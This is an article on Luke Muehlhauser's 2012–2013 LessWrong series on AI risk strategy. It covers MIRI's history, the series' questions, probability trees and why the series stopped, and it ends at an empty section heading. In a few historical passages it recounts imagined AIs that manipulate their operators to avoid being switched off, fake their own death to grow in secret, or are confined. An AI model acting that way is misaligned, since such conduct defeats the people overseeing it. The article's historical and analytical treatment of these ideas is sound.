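# Luke Muehlhauser's "AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis" (2012)

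## The plan of March 2012 and the two posts on history

"AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis" is a series of six posts that Luke Muehlhauser published between March 2012 and September 2013 on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality. Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit that worked on the danger from machines far more intelligent than people. He wanted to find out which actions beforehand would most help the arrival of such machines go well. The posts are mostly groundwork for that inquiry.

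Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki. By 2010 its official mission had shifted towards developing the theory of safe AI and otherwise improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology. (It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013.) Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed staff in February 2011 and noted that the institute spent about $500,000 a year and took in $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel. Karnofsky accepted many of the institute's premises, but told the staff that he had little sense of whether they were the right team and saw few achievements he would call impressive.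 They answered that they were trying to get into academic journals partly to prove themselves.

Muehlhauser arrived two months later. He later told Gizmodo that he had been shocked to learn that fewer than five people in the world studied the problem full-time, and that he left a job as a network administrator in Los Angeles to become an intern. He joined the research staff in September 2011 and took over as head in November. Many of his changes were administrative. While still an intern, he spent more than a hundred hours on the institute's first strategic plan. Over the following months the institute built its first donor database, adopted ordinary bookkeeping practices and began to issue monthly progress reports. The plan also foresaw moving the institute's rationality training to a separate organisation so that the staff could concentrate on research, as mentioned in an interview on MIRI's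 site (2011). According to MIRI (2012), by the spring of 2012 the researchers had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than they had published in all earlier years combined. The earlier total was small, but the increase partly answered Karnofsky's complaint.

Three ideas recur in the series. The oldest is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good set out in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. People at the institute also called this a "takeoff", or a "hard takeoff" if it was very fast. A Friendly AI is a superhuman AI whose goals are good for humanity. Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World* (2011) includes a summary by the researcher Daniel Dewey of the case for expecting an unfriendly AI by default.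 Dewey argues that human values are complicated and easy to get wrong, so an AI will share them only if its builders make a considerable effort to put them there.

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. It mattered for strategy because emulated people might think much faster than we do and so solve the problem of Friendly AI in time. The worry was that the same research would first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows the brain's mechanisms without reproducing any particular person, so there is no assurance that it would have human values.

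### The introductory post

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis*, did not argue that AI is dangerous. He addressed readers who already believed that it could cause human extinction or help to build a utopia, and asked what they should do about it. For the wording he went to Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong: "In what direction should we nudge the future" so as to get the best chance of a good intelligence explosion? (Wei Dai had written "Singularity". Muehlhauser substituted the narrower term.)

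In the post that asked the question, Wei Dai had also suggested an answer, which was that it might be better to raise human intelligence first, for instance by embryo selection or brain emulation, and hold back AI in the meantime. Wei Dai argued that people seem at best just barely clever enough to build an unfriendly superhuman AI, and that it would be surprising if a Friendly one required no more cleverness. Muehlhauser's introduction includes none of this, and the series returned to raising human intelligence only in its last instalment, eighteen months later.

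Muehlhauser gave two reasons for a public discussion. One was to gather more expertise on the expected value of particular interventions, meaning the worth of their possible results weighted by probability. He named four for comparison:

- raising awareness of the dangers;
- forming a team to build Friendly AI;
- differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it;
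- research on confining an AI so that it cannot act freely on the world.

Muehlhauser's other reason was that nobody can run several intelligence explosions and keep the approach that works best, because a single bad one may leave no chance to try again. Strategy therefore has to rest on prediction, which is why he called the exercise a test of applied rationality.

The argument rules out experimenting with the whole event but leaves open how much people could learn by experimenting with parts of it, which commenters disputed. One favoured steering AI projects towards an Oracle AI, a system restricted to answering questions, because it would allow some tests, while the direct route to Friendly AI allows none. If capabilities rose at a moderate pace, there might be a period in which to use it. Another replied that an oracle is a short step from an unfriendly AI but still a long way from a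 Friendly one, because someone still has to solve ethics. The case for oracles depends heavily on how long that period would last, which neither commenter could say.

Muehlhauser recommended three readings before the rest of the series: a paper he had written with his colleague Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"; Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008); and "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010) by the philosopher David Chalmers. The first existed only as a draft in early March 2012. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012) lists its release among February's work.

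The example questions come from two places. Thirteen come from *So You Want to Save the World*, where Muehlhauser had sorted open problems into safe designs for AI, safe goals for AI, and strategy. They include how to predict technological development, how to lower the risk of an AI arms race, and which problems people must solve themselves and which they can leave to an AI. Twelve more come from a two-day workshop held after the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, in October 2011. Salamon and Muehlhauser wrote it up as the *Singularity Summit 2011 Workshop Report*, which MIRI also lists for February. The workshop questions are varied. They include "How hard will a takeoff be?", a question about doing Friendly AI research on a seastead (a settlement at sea outside any state's control), and another about whether environmentalists could learn to care about existential risk,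 the risk that humanity will go extinct or have its prospects permanently ruined.

In the LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, readers quoted the workshop report's estimate of a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if AI designed from scratch came before brain emulation. They also quoted the group's best guess that humanity should not speed up emulation, because doing so would probably bring superhuman machines sooner and leave less time to prepare. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how these opinions were collected.

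In the same discussion, one reader wondered why LessWrong had so much on decision theory but so little on strategy. The answer was that almost none of the existing strategy work was public. Staff of the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, had spent thousands of hours discussing strategy, and the Singularity Institute had held a series of ten-hour strategy meetings that January. Much of the result was going into a book Bostrom was writing. Muehlhauser's series would have opened part of this conversation to outsiders.

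One of the fullest replies to the first post came from the commenter who favoured oracles, a member of FHI. He went through the example questions almost one by one. On the speed of takeoff, he recommended scenario planning over probability estimates because there was so little useful data. Muehlhauser took the opposite approach a month later. The commenter also recalled that his FHI colleagues had put chances of between 20% and 80% on each of several conditional claims (that AI is possible this century, that it would then improve explosively, that this would end in disaster), which multiplied out to roughly 10–20%. Another reader wanted to add questions about method, such as how to combine several people's probability estimates and whether other fields have an art of strategy worth copying.

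### What the series was to contain

Muehlhauser described the first post as both an introduction and a table of contents for an "ongoing strategic analysis". Some surviving copies are missing the table, and the fullest has only one entry, "Introduction (this post)", followed by three dots. Links from later posts back to the introduction include titles and dates, so they can stand in for the missing entries. The introduction was online by 6 March, when someone linked to it in a comment under another LessWrong post, *The Singularity Institute has started publishing monthly progress reports*.

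| Instalment | Date |
|---|---|
| Introduction and table of contents | early March 2012 |
| Humanity's Efforts So Far | 21 March 2012 |
| A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments | 31 March 2012 |
| Questions We Want Answered | 1 April 2012 |
| Strategic Analysis Via Probability Tree | 7 April 2012 |
| Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI | 27 September 2013 |

There is no list of unwritten posts. The three dots suggest that Muehlhauser kept the contents open and added each instalment as he finished it. He promised little along the way. In the introduction he said the series would tackle questions of the kind he had listed, and in the timeline he wrote that he would "perhaps" carry it past 1993 in a future post. In *Questions We Want Answered* (2012) he asked readers which three to five questions were the easiest targets for productive analysis on LessWrong, which implies that he meant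 to address some of them. The instalments do follow a rough plan, with the history first, then the questions, then a method for answering them.

### Humanity's Efforts So Far

Muehlhauser wrote the post of 21 March to bring everyone "up to speed", and said at the top that it contained no strategy. He began with Samuel Butler, who worried in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. He then covered the Czech play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", and Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. In 1970, Good called for an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion by 1980. Muehlhauser remarked that no such association existed until at least 1991, and that the thorough discussion had arguably still not taken place.

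For the modern period, Muehlhauser gave most credit to the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge and to the extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. Enthusiasts for future technology argued there about Friendly AI, oracles and many other topics long before these appeared in academic publications. Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and Bostrom all took part, and each has a section of the post. Muehlhauser presented Hanson as the dissenter, who expected a more gradual intelligence explosion than Yudkowsky did. He also noted that a separate academic literature on "machine ethics" had developed about less powerful systems, and that its authors and the people worried about extinction hardly talked to each other.

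The longest section is about Yudkowsky, and Muehlhauser apologised for this in advance because the two worked together. He called Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) brilliant and frustrating, and listed about three dozen earlier works that Yudkowsky could have cited but did not. He also reported that almost none of the technical research from 2005 to 2007 had been published, partly because the institute feared speeding up AI without matching progress on safety.

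The post ends by listing what people had done by 2012 under the headings of talk, organisation, resources, outreach and research. They had spent hundreds of thousands of hours on talk. Research had gone mostly into working out what the problem was and how much to worry about it, and Muehlhauser conceded that most of the known problems were not yet well defined. This makes it difficult to compare interventions, because the value of work on a poorly defined problem is hard to estimate.

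Several readers disliked the tone. One laughed out loud at the biography of Yudkowsky, thought it premature to place him in "the pantheon of history", and added that passages like this were why outsiders accused LessWrong of worshipping him. Another compared the style to a school textbook assessing George Washington's battle plans. A third objected to the claim that the most advanced work in decision theory anywhere was taking place on the community's mailing list. Muehlhauser seems to have revised the claim in response, since the text now reads "some of the most interesting work". Another reader said, not entirely seriously, that such a concrete summary had cut his hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 per cent.

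### The timeline of ideas

Ten days later, Muehlhauser (2012) covered the early part of this history again in *A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments*. This time he left out people and institutions and recorded when each significant new idea about AI as a catastrophic risk first appeared, in thirteen entries from 1863 to 1993. He wrote at the start that the ideas had changed gradually as they passed from person to person, and had not come from "a Few Great Men".

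Several entries are surprisingly early. Historians usually begin with Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion, as Burden et al. (2023) do in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Muehlhauser found the idea in a text Good wrote in 1959, four decades before the institute existed. In it, Good said that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that what matters is to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which is the case for Friendly AI in outline.

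By 1970 Good had also rejected the idea that people could simply switch a dangerous machine off. The machine might recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and pick older men who had no fear of losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots and turn public ridicule on anyone who objected. Good concluded that people should attend to the machine's motivation. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), two superpowers race to build superintelligent computers. In the same year, a non-fiction writer named Cade argued that such a race would end with the whole Earth under one central authority.

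Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) contains the most of these ideas. A program that spreads from computer to computer learns to improve its own intelligence, and comes to seek self-preservation and more resources as means to its ends. It then fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret before turning on people. Muehlhauser labelled these elements "convergent instrumental goals" and a "treacherous turn", terms he took from Bostrom's recent and forthcoming work. These modern labels make the story look more like a theory than it was, because Ryan imagined a machine faking its death but did not argue that machines in general would have reason to do so. The claim to priority is much firmer for Good, who wrote out his reasoning.

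A reader named Dmytry raised a different objection, that Muehlhauser had cherry-picked. Most people with relevant expertise doubted the whole scenario, Dmytry said, and the list included none of them. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised it before 1993. Dmytry answered that nobody writes refutations of an idea before others have begun to promote it. That seems right, so the timeline shows how old the arguments are but little about how informed people at the time would have judged them.

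Wei Dai, whose question had opened the series, raised the objection most relevant to it. On 1 April Wei Dai wrote that the post was probably not worth Muehlhauser's time, because knowing who first had which idea does little to help decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that research and editing assistants had done most of the work on both history posts. He thought the history could reduce unwarranted hero worship and help predict how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that was new to him, but he had found none.

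If people keep arriving at the same worry independently, raising awareness may be worth less than it seems, since some of them would have arrived at it anyway. Muehlhauser did not pursue this implication for strategy. He posted the list of questions the same day.

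## The twenty-five questions and the probability tree, April 2012

Muehlhauser posted the list under his username, lukeprog. The twenty-five questions are numbered but in no particular order, and he promised to keep the numbers fixed so that people could refer to questions by number. The grouping below is not his.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Forecasting and takeoff | 1. How to predict technological development; 12. How to model the economics of emulations and self-improving systems; 20. How hard a takeoff will be |
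| Which technologies to speed up | 2. Which kinds of differential technological development to encourage; 15. How strongly neuroscience feeds into AI rather than emulation; 16. Whether there is a safe way to do uploads without producing neuromorphic AI; 22. Which kinds of Oracle AI there are, and whether any is both safe and feasible |
| Races, governments and buying time | 4. How to reduce the risk of an AI arms race; 8. How to deal with governments and corporations; 19. How difficult it is to stabilise the world so that people can work on Friendly AI slowly |
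| Money, talent and priorities | 5. How to raise the "sanity waterline" (the general standard of reasoning), and how much this would help; 6. How to attract funding, support and research; 7. Which interventions to prioritise; 9. How donors can get the most risk reduction for their money; 10. How AI compares with other existential risks; 18. How to recruit talent |
| The Friendly AI project | 11. Which problems people must solve and which they can leave to an AI; 13. How to be sure the team is altruistic; 14. How hard Friendly AI is; 17. How much to spend on security |
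| Hazards of information and computation | 3. Which open problems are safe to discuss; 23. How much to worry about "metacomputational hazards" |
| How to do strategy | 21. What strategy is worth compared with direct work; 24. How to get better at answering strategy questions; 25. How people in other fields answer them |

Twenty-two of these questions come from the examples in the introduction. Muehlhauser dropped the examples about seasteads, environmentalists and bad publicity, and added questions 23, 24 and 25. Wei Dai had suggested 24 and 25 in the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, partly because he was concerned that people who come up with strategic ideas may overrate them if they also decide the strategy. A possible remedy was to have some people look for new insights while others keep track of the overall picture.

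Muehlhauser also expanded several of the older questions. Under question 20 he asked how much intelligence depends on algorithms and how much on content, such as accumulated knowledge. If it depends mostly on good algorithms, one discovery could produce a very large jump, whereas knowledge takes time to collect. He also asked how much a takeoff would depend on slow real-world experiments, which would hold an AI back however fast it thought. One reader added that greater intelligence barely helps with some problems. For example, small errors in a weather forecast grow exponentially, so even a replica of the Earth with a single atom wrong would not predict the weather very well.

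Questions 3 and 23 are about harm from the work itself. Question 3 concerns information hazards, Bostrom's term for risks that arise from spreading true information. Muehlhauser wondered whether it was safe to discuss strategic questions that involve government intervention, or acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting each other. One of the "metacomputational hazards" in question 23 is that an AI that modelled people in enough detail might create conscious beings inside the model. A "nonperson predicate" would be a test for ruling this out. Another hazard is that an oracle might bring about the events it predicted.

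Stuart Armstrong, the FHI researcher who favoured oracles, had already answered most of the older questions under the introduction, some with much more substance than others. He suggested reducing the risk of an arms race by having companies own shares in one another, having investment funds set disclosure requirements for AI, and rewarding the publication of interim results. He answered the question of how to develop economic models of emulations with "With thought and research" and a smiley, and the question of how much to spend on security with "We'll see at the time."

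On question 2, he recommended pushing for whole brain emulation, with brain scanning first and an emphasis on uploading actual people in full. The reason for putting scanning first is that better models of neurons might also help someone build neuromorphic AI, while better scanning probably would not. Participants in the 2011 workshop had leaned against speeding up emulation.

### What readers picked

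Few readers took up Muehlhauser's request to pick out the "low-hanging fruit". Three gave lists, which had no questions in common. One chose 14, 16 and 25. Another chose 5, 7, 9, 18 and 24, remarked on how few people were responding, and suggested a poll, or posting each question as a separate comment for others to vote on. The third chose 3, 11, 22 and 23, answered each in a sentence or two ("Not much. It's way too early", on metacomputational hazards), and seems to have taken "low-hanging" to mean quick to answer.

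Question 14 got the most useful discussion. The reader who picked it thought building Friendly AI was so hard that nobody should try unless they were smarter than human or had a great deal of subjective time, as a fast emulation would. Someone replied that this makes sense only if there is a good chance of a second round. Humanity would have to reach emulation or enhanced intelligence before a catastrophe, and a sane Friendly AI project would then have to dominate what followed. The person who replied thought both were unlikely. People have also produced impressive theories within a few decades, so not yet seeing how to build a Friendly AI is only weak evidence that nobody will. Neither of them estimated the probability of a second round, although the probability tree would soon require an estimate.

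On question 16, the same reader proposed confining an upload, forbidding it to operate on its own brain, and limiting the hardware so that the simulated neurons ran no faster than biological ones. If the upload turned into something inhuman, it would at least not be superintelligent, and the researchers could switch it off, improve the scanning and try again. This seems sensible for testing, but an emulation running at human speed lacks the extra subjective time that made emulation attractive under question 14, so the researchers would eventually have to lift the limit.

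The answers also depend on one another. One reader thought raising the sanity waterline was noble but a waste of effort, because there was no time, and wanted to concentrate on the academics who might build an unfriendly AI by accident. Another thought it very unlikely that anyone would develop AI within forty years, so the next generation would build it, and raising those children in a more rational culture would be among the best investments available. They disagreed about question 5 because they disagreed about timing, which is part of question 1. A third reader asked how people had decided to spend years writing about rationality, and to found an organisation for it, if they did not know how much this would help.

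### How the tree works

On 7 April Muehlhauser proposed organising the answers in a probability tree. He also mentioned morphological analysis, in which analysts list the main variables and the values each could take, then look for combinations that fit together. That method could have modelled the situation in more detail, but he chose the tree because it was simpler.

The tree starts with a chance node, a point at which the future can go in several ways, in this case depending on which transformative event comes first. Muehlhauser allowed five possibilities, which exclude one another and together cover every case, so their probabilities add up to 1.

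| What comes first | Probability |
|---|---|
| Friendly AI (FAI) | .01 |
| Unfriendly AI (uFAI) | .52 |
| Whole brain emulation (WBE) | .07 |
| Doom | .35 |
| Other | .05 |

He offered the figures only as an illustration. "Doom" presumably means a catastrophe that happens before any of the other events.

Each branch leads either to another chance node, where the future divides again, or to a terminal node, where the analysis stops. At a terminal node the analyst assigns a utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is. To evaluate a course of action, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, multiplies the result by the utility at the end of the path, and adds up the paths:

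expected utility = sum over all paths of (probability of the path × utility of its outcome)

Muehlhauser's first tree can't yet be used for this calculation because it has only one terminal node, Doom, with a utility of 0. Even the branch where unfriendly AI comes first is unfinished.

An analyst can extend the tree downstream by adding what might happen after each of the five events. After emulation, for instance, someone may or may not build a Friendly AI. The analyst can also extend it upstream by adding earlier events that affect which of the five comes first. Muehlhauser gave no example of such an event, but an arms race between governments would be one.

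In a third diagram, Muehlhauser added a possible action, a "private push" in which a non-state actor who cares passionately about safety invests $30 billion or more in whole brain emulation within thirty years. This actor might have a small chance of achieving emulation before any state did, uploading researchers who work on Friendly AI, and having them solve the Friendly AI problem before anyone created an unfriendly AI. The diagram compared the chances of each outcome with and without the push, so the tree could help with decisions as well as forecasts.

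Muehlhauser wrote that for a probability tree with hundreds or thousands of nodes, software could run sensitivity tests, which vary the inputs and measure how much the outcomes change. The tests would indicate which present actions did most to raise the chance of a good outcome, given the model. Someone would also have to choose which final outcomes to include and how much each is worth, and he noted that beliefs about multiverses and simulations might complicate the choice.

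But a tree grows too fast for this to be practical. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 endpoints, and twenty produce more than a million. For a larger model, Muehlhauser preferred an influence diagram, in which each variable appears once and arrows show which variables affect which others. If a variable depends on only two others, the modeler has to specify its probabilities only for the combinations of those two, however many variables the diagram contains. He gave the example of ICAM, a climate change model built in the software package Analytica.

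Readers arrived at a similar idea. One suggested turning the tree into a graph to avoid repeating the same endpoints. Another objected that this would make it much harder to get the numbers from people, because some kinds of graph need quantities less intuitive than conditional probabilities. The first reader replied that conditional probabilities would still work if the graph's links all had a direction and never formed a loop. Influence diagrams meet both conditions.

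### An example with the private push

Muehlhauser did not calculate what the push would be worth. The following example uses his five figures, but the other numbers are invented here to show how the method works.

Suppose the aim is to maximise the chance of a Friendly AI, whether it comes first or follows emulation, and that there is no hope of one if unfriendly AI comes first. Let *q* be the probability that Friendly AI follows if emulation comes first. If *q* is .3, the total is

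.01 + .07 × .3 = .031

Now suppose the push moves .05 of probability from unfriendly AI to emulation, so that emulation comes first with probability .12. The total becomes

.01 + .12 × .3 = .046

The push raises the total by .015, or one and a half percentage points. If *q* is only .05, the total rises from .0135 to .016, a gain of .0025. The guess for *q* therefore changes the value of the push sixfold. At $30 billion, a percentage point costs $20 billion in the optimistic case and $120 billion in the pessimistic one.

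The guess can also change which intervention looks best. A rival project might work on Friendly AI directly and raise the chance that Friendly AI comes first from .01 to .02, again at the expense of unfriendly AI. That project gains .01 whatever *q* is, while the push gains .05 × *q*, so the push is better only if *q* is above .2. The two readers who argued about a second round were in effect arguing about *q*, and on these numbers they would only need to settle whether it is above .2.

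The example assumes that all the money helps emulation. If some of the research leads to neuromorphic AI instead, part of the .05 goes back to the unfriendly branch and the gain shrinks in proportion. The size of that part is the subject of question 15, so a full calculation would need at least one more guess.

### What readers objected to

A reader pointed out an easily fixed mistake in the diagram of the private push. Muehlhauser had labelled the branches with conditional probabilities, such as the chance of Friendly AI given the push and the chance of Friendly AI given no push. Each set of figures, under "push" and under "no push", should have added up to 1, but they did not. The reader suggested either changing them to joint probabilities, which include the chance that the push happens, or giving the push its own node and attaching the outcomes to each of its branches. A separate node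 suits Muehlhauser's purpose better, because a donor deciding whether to fund the push needs to compare the outcomes with and without it, and the probability that the donor will say yes is irrelevant.

Another reader found the post weird because it explained how to use decision trees but not how to assign the probabilities or why anyone should care.

A pessimistic reader raised a more serious objection to the categories, arguing that each one covers a huge number of different possibilities and that nobody has a way to find the total. The categories also don't match the kinds of work people might fund. A Friendly AI could come out of ordinary AI research, through a simple insight that would occur only to someone working out why the last version kept destroying half of itself instead of improving. An unfriendly AI could come out of a failed attempt at a Friendly one, and it would be a different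 kind of machine from the others in its category, with its own probability.

The value of funding a Friendly AI team depends partly on what happens if the team fails. A commenter under the introduction had argued that a nearly Friendly AI could be worse than an indifferent one, since it might keep people alive in conditions they would hate. If so, a single unfriendly branch with a single utility would hide the main danger of the project. Someone could split the branch, but that alone may change the estimates. In *What are the odds?* (2025), dividing one category in two raises one of four multiplied probabilities from 50% to 75%, and the chance of disaster from 6.25% to 9.375%, although the estimator knows no more than before.

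The pessimistic reader also distrusted intuitions about what a "random" AI would do. Most random programs crash, and most of the rest do one or two very simple things. Something similar might be true of the goals that survive repeated self-improvement, depending on the AI's design. This is a good reason not to treat the .52 as a measurement, but it is less help to someone choosing between projects now, who has to guess about the same thing whether or not anyone writes the guess down.

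A commenter who appears to be Muehlhauser worried that putting "so many made-up probabilities" into a tree might not help much: "I'm not sure if that's true, but I'm worried about it." The post includes a related warning that a model can be internally consistent and still have no connection with the real world. Sensitivity testing partly addresses these concerns. In the example of the push, it shows which guess to examine first and how accurate that guess has to be, although the invented numbers do not establish what anyone should fund. This is harder to see in a verbal argument. But the threshold of one in five comes from other invented numbers, and in a tree with a thousand nodes it would be difficult to track how much the result depended on each. One reader suggested storing the tree in a format that linked every probability to the evidence for it, which would at least have shown which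 ones were unsupported.

Armstrong preferred not to use probabilities when there was little to base them on, so he had recommended scenario planning for the speed of takeoff. Scenario planners describe several different futures and look for a strategy that does tolerably well in all of them. In the example, this would favour the direct project, which gains .01 in both cases, over the push, which gains only .0025 in the bad one. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, later recommended the approach for AI strategy, though as a complement to forecasting. Its weakness is that planners still have to choose which futures to include, partly by judging how likely they are.

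Armstrong's FHI colleagues had still used numbers in their chain of estimates, which ran from AI this century through an intelligence explosion to disaster. Armstrong could not find the individual figures, but he remembered a total of 10–20% for the whole chain. If there were three steps, that means an average of roughly 46% to 58% per step. The total would have been under 1% if all three steps were at 20%, the bottom of the range he gave, and 51% if they were all at 80%, the top. The chain is a single path through a probability tree, so it leaves out disasters that do not involve an explosion. It also cannot be compared directly with Muehlhauser's .52, which has no deadline and concerns only what comes first.

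Armstrong was more worried than his colleagues. He suspected this was an anchoring effect, because he had come to FHI through an interest in AI risk and spent much more time on LessWrong than they did. His considered opinion was therefore that AI was less risky than he individually believed. He had moved his estimate some way towards those of his colleagues, which was an informal answer to Wei Dai's question about combining several people's estimates.

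## Why the series stopped, 2012 to 2013

In August 2012, four months after the probability tree, Wei Dai asked on LessWrong why neither the community nor the Singularity Institute had produced any good strategists. Wei Dai had heard that the institute's staff had written a lot about strategy, none of it in publishable form, and that people felt the work was going in circles. Muehlhauser replied that two of his most knowledgeable researchers had become unavailable, because Anna Salamon was launching the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which took over the institute's rationality training, and Carl Shulman was on unpaid leave. Muehlhauser had not continued his own series because he had other priorities and had reached a point where continuing would be "a lot of work" without clear write-ups of the standard material, which he expected a planned "AI risk wiki" to supply.

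Wei Dai then asked how long the staff of both institutes would need, working on nothing else, to argue for one specific strategy while accounting for every known consideration. Muehlhauser pointed to the recommendations FHI planned to issue around the time of Bostrom's book, and to the wiki, whose first full version he thought possible within two years. He agreed that "bogged down" described the current situation. He could have put the known arguments into a probability tree, but he thought both institutes were still in "the qualitative stage that normally precedes quantitative analysis". Only some narrower problems were ready for that analysis, such as what economic models of past jumps in problem-solving power imply about self-improving AI.

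Wei Dai doubted that the rest would follow so quickly. A small Friendly AI team working in secret, with limited time, can have only limited confidence that its design is correct. Anyone deciding whether to fund the team would want to know how much, but Wei Dai knew no way to get that figure except by making it up. Wei Dai thought this problem alone could occupy a team for several years. Muehlhauser answered that the recommendations would not be final. Many would be for policies that made some progress and also provided information, such as how hard Friendly AI is. The analysis would then need to settle much less, since people could act before it was complete. His answer is also close to the argument he later gave for doing technical work instead.

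### The wiki and the money

In *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (May 2012), Muehlhauser proposed a wiki of more than a hundred articles, written by selected authors at about the level of *Scientific American*, on topics from AI arms races to neuromorphic AI. Most would contain research that then existed only "in the brains and Google docs" of a few people. A newcomer who wanted a clear picture had to read several books and hundreds of articles and posts, fill in the missing steps, and then talk to the experts for dozens of hours.

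Muehlhauser's rough budget was $462,000 over two years: $384,000 for remote researchers and writers, $48,000 for staff time and $30,000 for the site. That total is nearly as much as the whole institute was spending per year when Karnofsky visited. The real cost might have been higher, because Muehlhauser described the staff time as 80 hours a week for 24 months but entered it as 1,920 hours, which is 80 hours a month. At the same hourly rate, 80 hours a week would have cost around $208,000.

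Wei Dai advised against it, and suggested instead writing down the unpublished ideas as concisely as possible in posts or papers, improving LessWrong's existing wiki, and trying to make AI risk an academic discipline. Wei Dai had also noticed that Muehlhauser's series on metaethics and on AI strategy both set out the basics in preparation for "the good stuff" and then petered out before reaching it, and did not want the institute to repeat this on a larger scale. Muehlhauser replied that all three suggestions were already in the works, but did not respond to the remark about petering out. The remark was fair to the strategy series, which had not yet got past its groundwork.

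The institute followed the advice about the existing wiki. By November, according to *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki*, it had created or greatly expanded a set of articles there "in preparation for a more ambitious scholarly AI risk wiki". The scholarly wiki seems never to have appeared. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists papers, book chapters, blog posts and interviews, but no wiki.

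Muehlhauser had also tried to raise money for strategy research itself. In June 2012, in a short post called "Strategic research on AI risk", he used the example of Norman Rasmussen, the nuclear engineer who led a study of reactor safety in the 1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island. The example suits the series because Rasmussen's team used event trees, which are closely related to the probability tree. One objection was that Muehlhauser may have chosen Rasmussen in hindsight. If many people analyse risks, some will turn out to be right, so one success is weak evidence of how often the method works. Reactor analysts could also use failure records for pumps and valves, and no similar records exist for superhuman AI.

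A month later, in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, Muehlhauser wrote that he would have liked "the cash to hire a researcher" to continue *AI Risk and Opportunity*. He conceded that the institute had not done much to estimate the current level of AI risk, one of the plan's goals, although Salamon was building a simple model. Launching CFAR had taken a lot of effort, and one donor had not paid a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders. Donors in general were anxious for the institute to move from building a movement to research on Friendly AI, and Muehlhauser had been pressing for this since he took charge. So even if he had found more money, donors might not have given it for strategy work.

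### The change of priorities

The institute sold the Singularity Summit in December 2012, according to Timelines. It no longer ran rationality training either, so only research was left. In April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into outreach and give priority to the mathematics of Friendly AI. The decision followed dozens of hours of planning between January and March and advice from more than twenty outsiders.

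The announcement distinguished strategic research, which studies how technologies will develop and which interventions are most promising, from expository research, which explains what insiders already know. MIRI still valued good strategic research. Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had just spent most of three months on the economics of an intelligence explosion. But few people had the knowledge and ability to contribute, and newcomers could not easily catch up because so little of the existing analysis had been written up clearly. The wiki was supposed to solve this problem, but MIRI decided not to invest much in exposition either, partly because Bostrom's book was forthcoming.

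Mathematical research was easier to organise. A workshop with four participants in November 2012 had produced a new probabilistic logic, and MIRI expected further workshops to cost about $5,000 each. Mathematicians could also take an interest in a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI, whereas an essay on strategy depends on several assumptions that an academic reader may reject. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

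On 27 October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three critics: Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt (then a computer science graduate student at Stanford) and Dario Amodei (then a biophysics postdoc there). In Open Philanthropy's edited transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser explained why he had changed his mind at the beginning of that year. He thought somebody had to start making technical progress and that nobody else would. He said technical work attracted more interest from academics and drew stronger thinkers, who might then turn to strategy. He was already recruiting workshop participants to a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book. He added that FHI, CFAR and the Centre for Effective Altruism had taken over much of what MIRI used to do.

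Muehlhauser also expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build Friendly AI. His example was the worry that an almost-Friendly AI might be worse than an indifferent one. To judge how serious this is, one would want to know how many such designs lie close to a Friendly one and how much extra work it takes to get past them. He did not expect to learn this "from a philosopher's chair".

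The critics disputed several of these points. Steinhardt was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, or that builders had to design safety in from the start. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it to a system. Amodei was sceptical that an AI would be dangerous because it contained a part developed without any thought of Friendly AI, such as a visual system that Google might build. Yudkowsky was mostly content to use such a part, provided it only supplied information and had no role in how the AI modified itself. He was much more pessimistic about adding Friendliness to a finished system whose overall design had ignored it.

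According to MIRI's (2014) summary, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it hard. This bears on whether MIRI had to do the work because nobody else would. Karnofsky also argued that it would be best to solve many of the hardest problems later, with more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that there might be no time left by then, and that tools powerful enough to help much might not be safe. They disagreed about how fast AI would develop, which was one of the twenty-five questions. MIRI had to assume an answer to that question to decide that technical work should come first.

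### The dispute with Wei Dai

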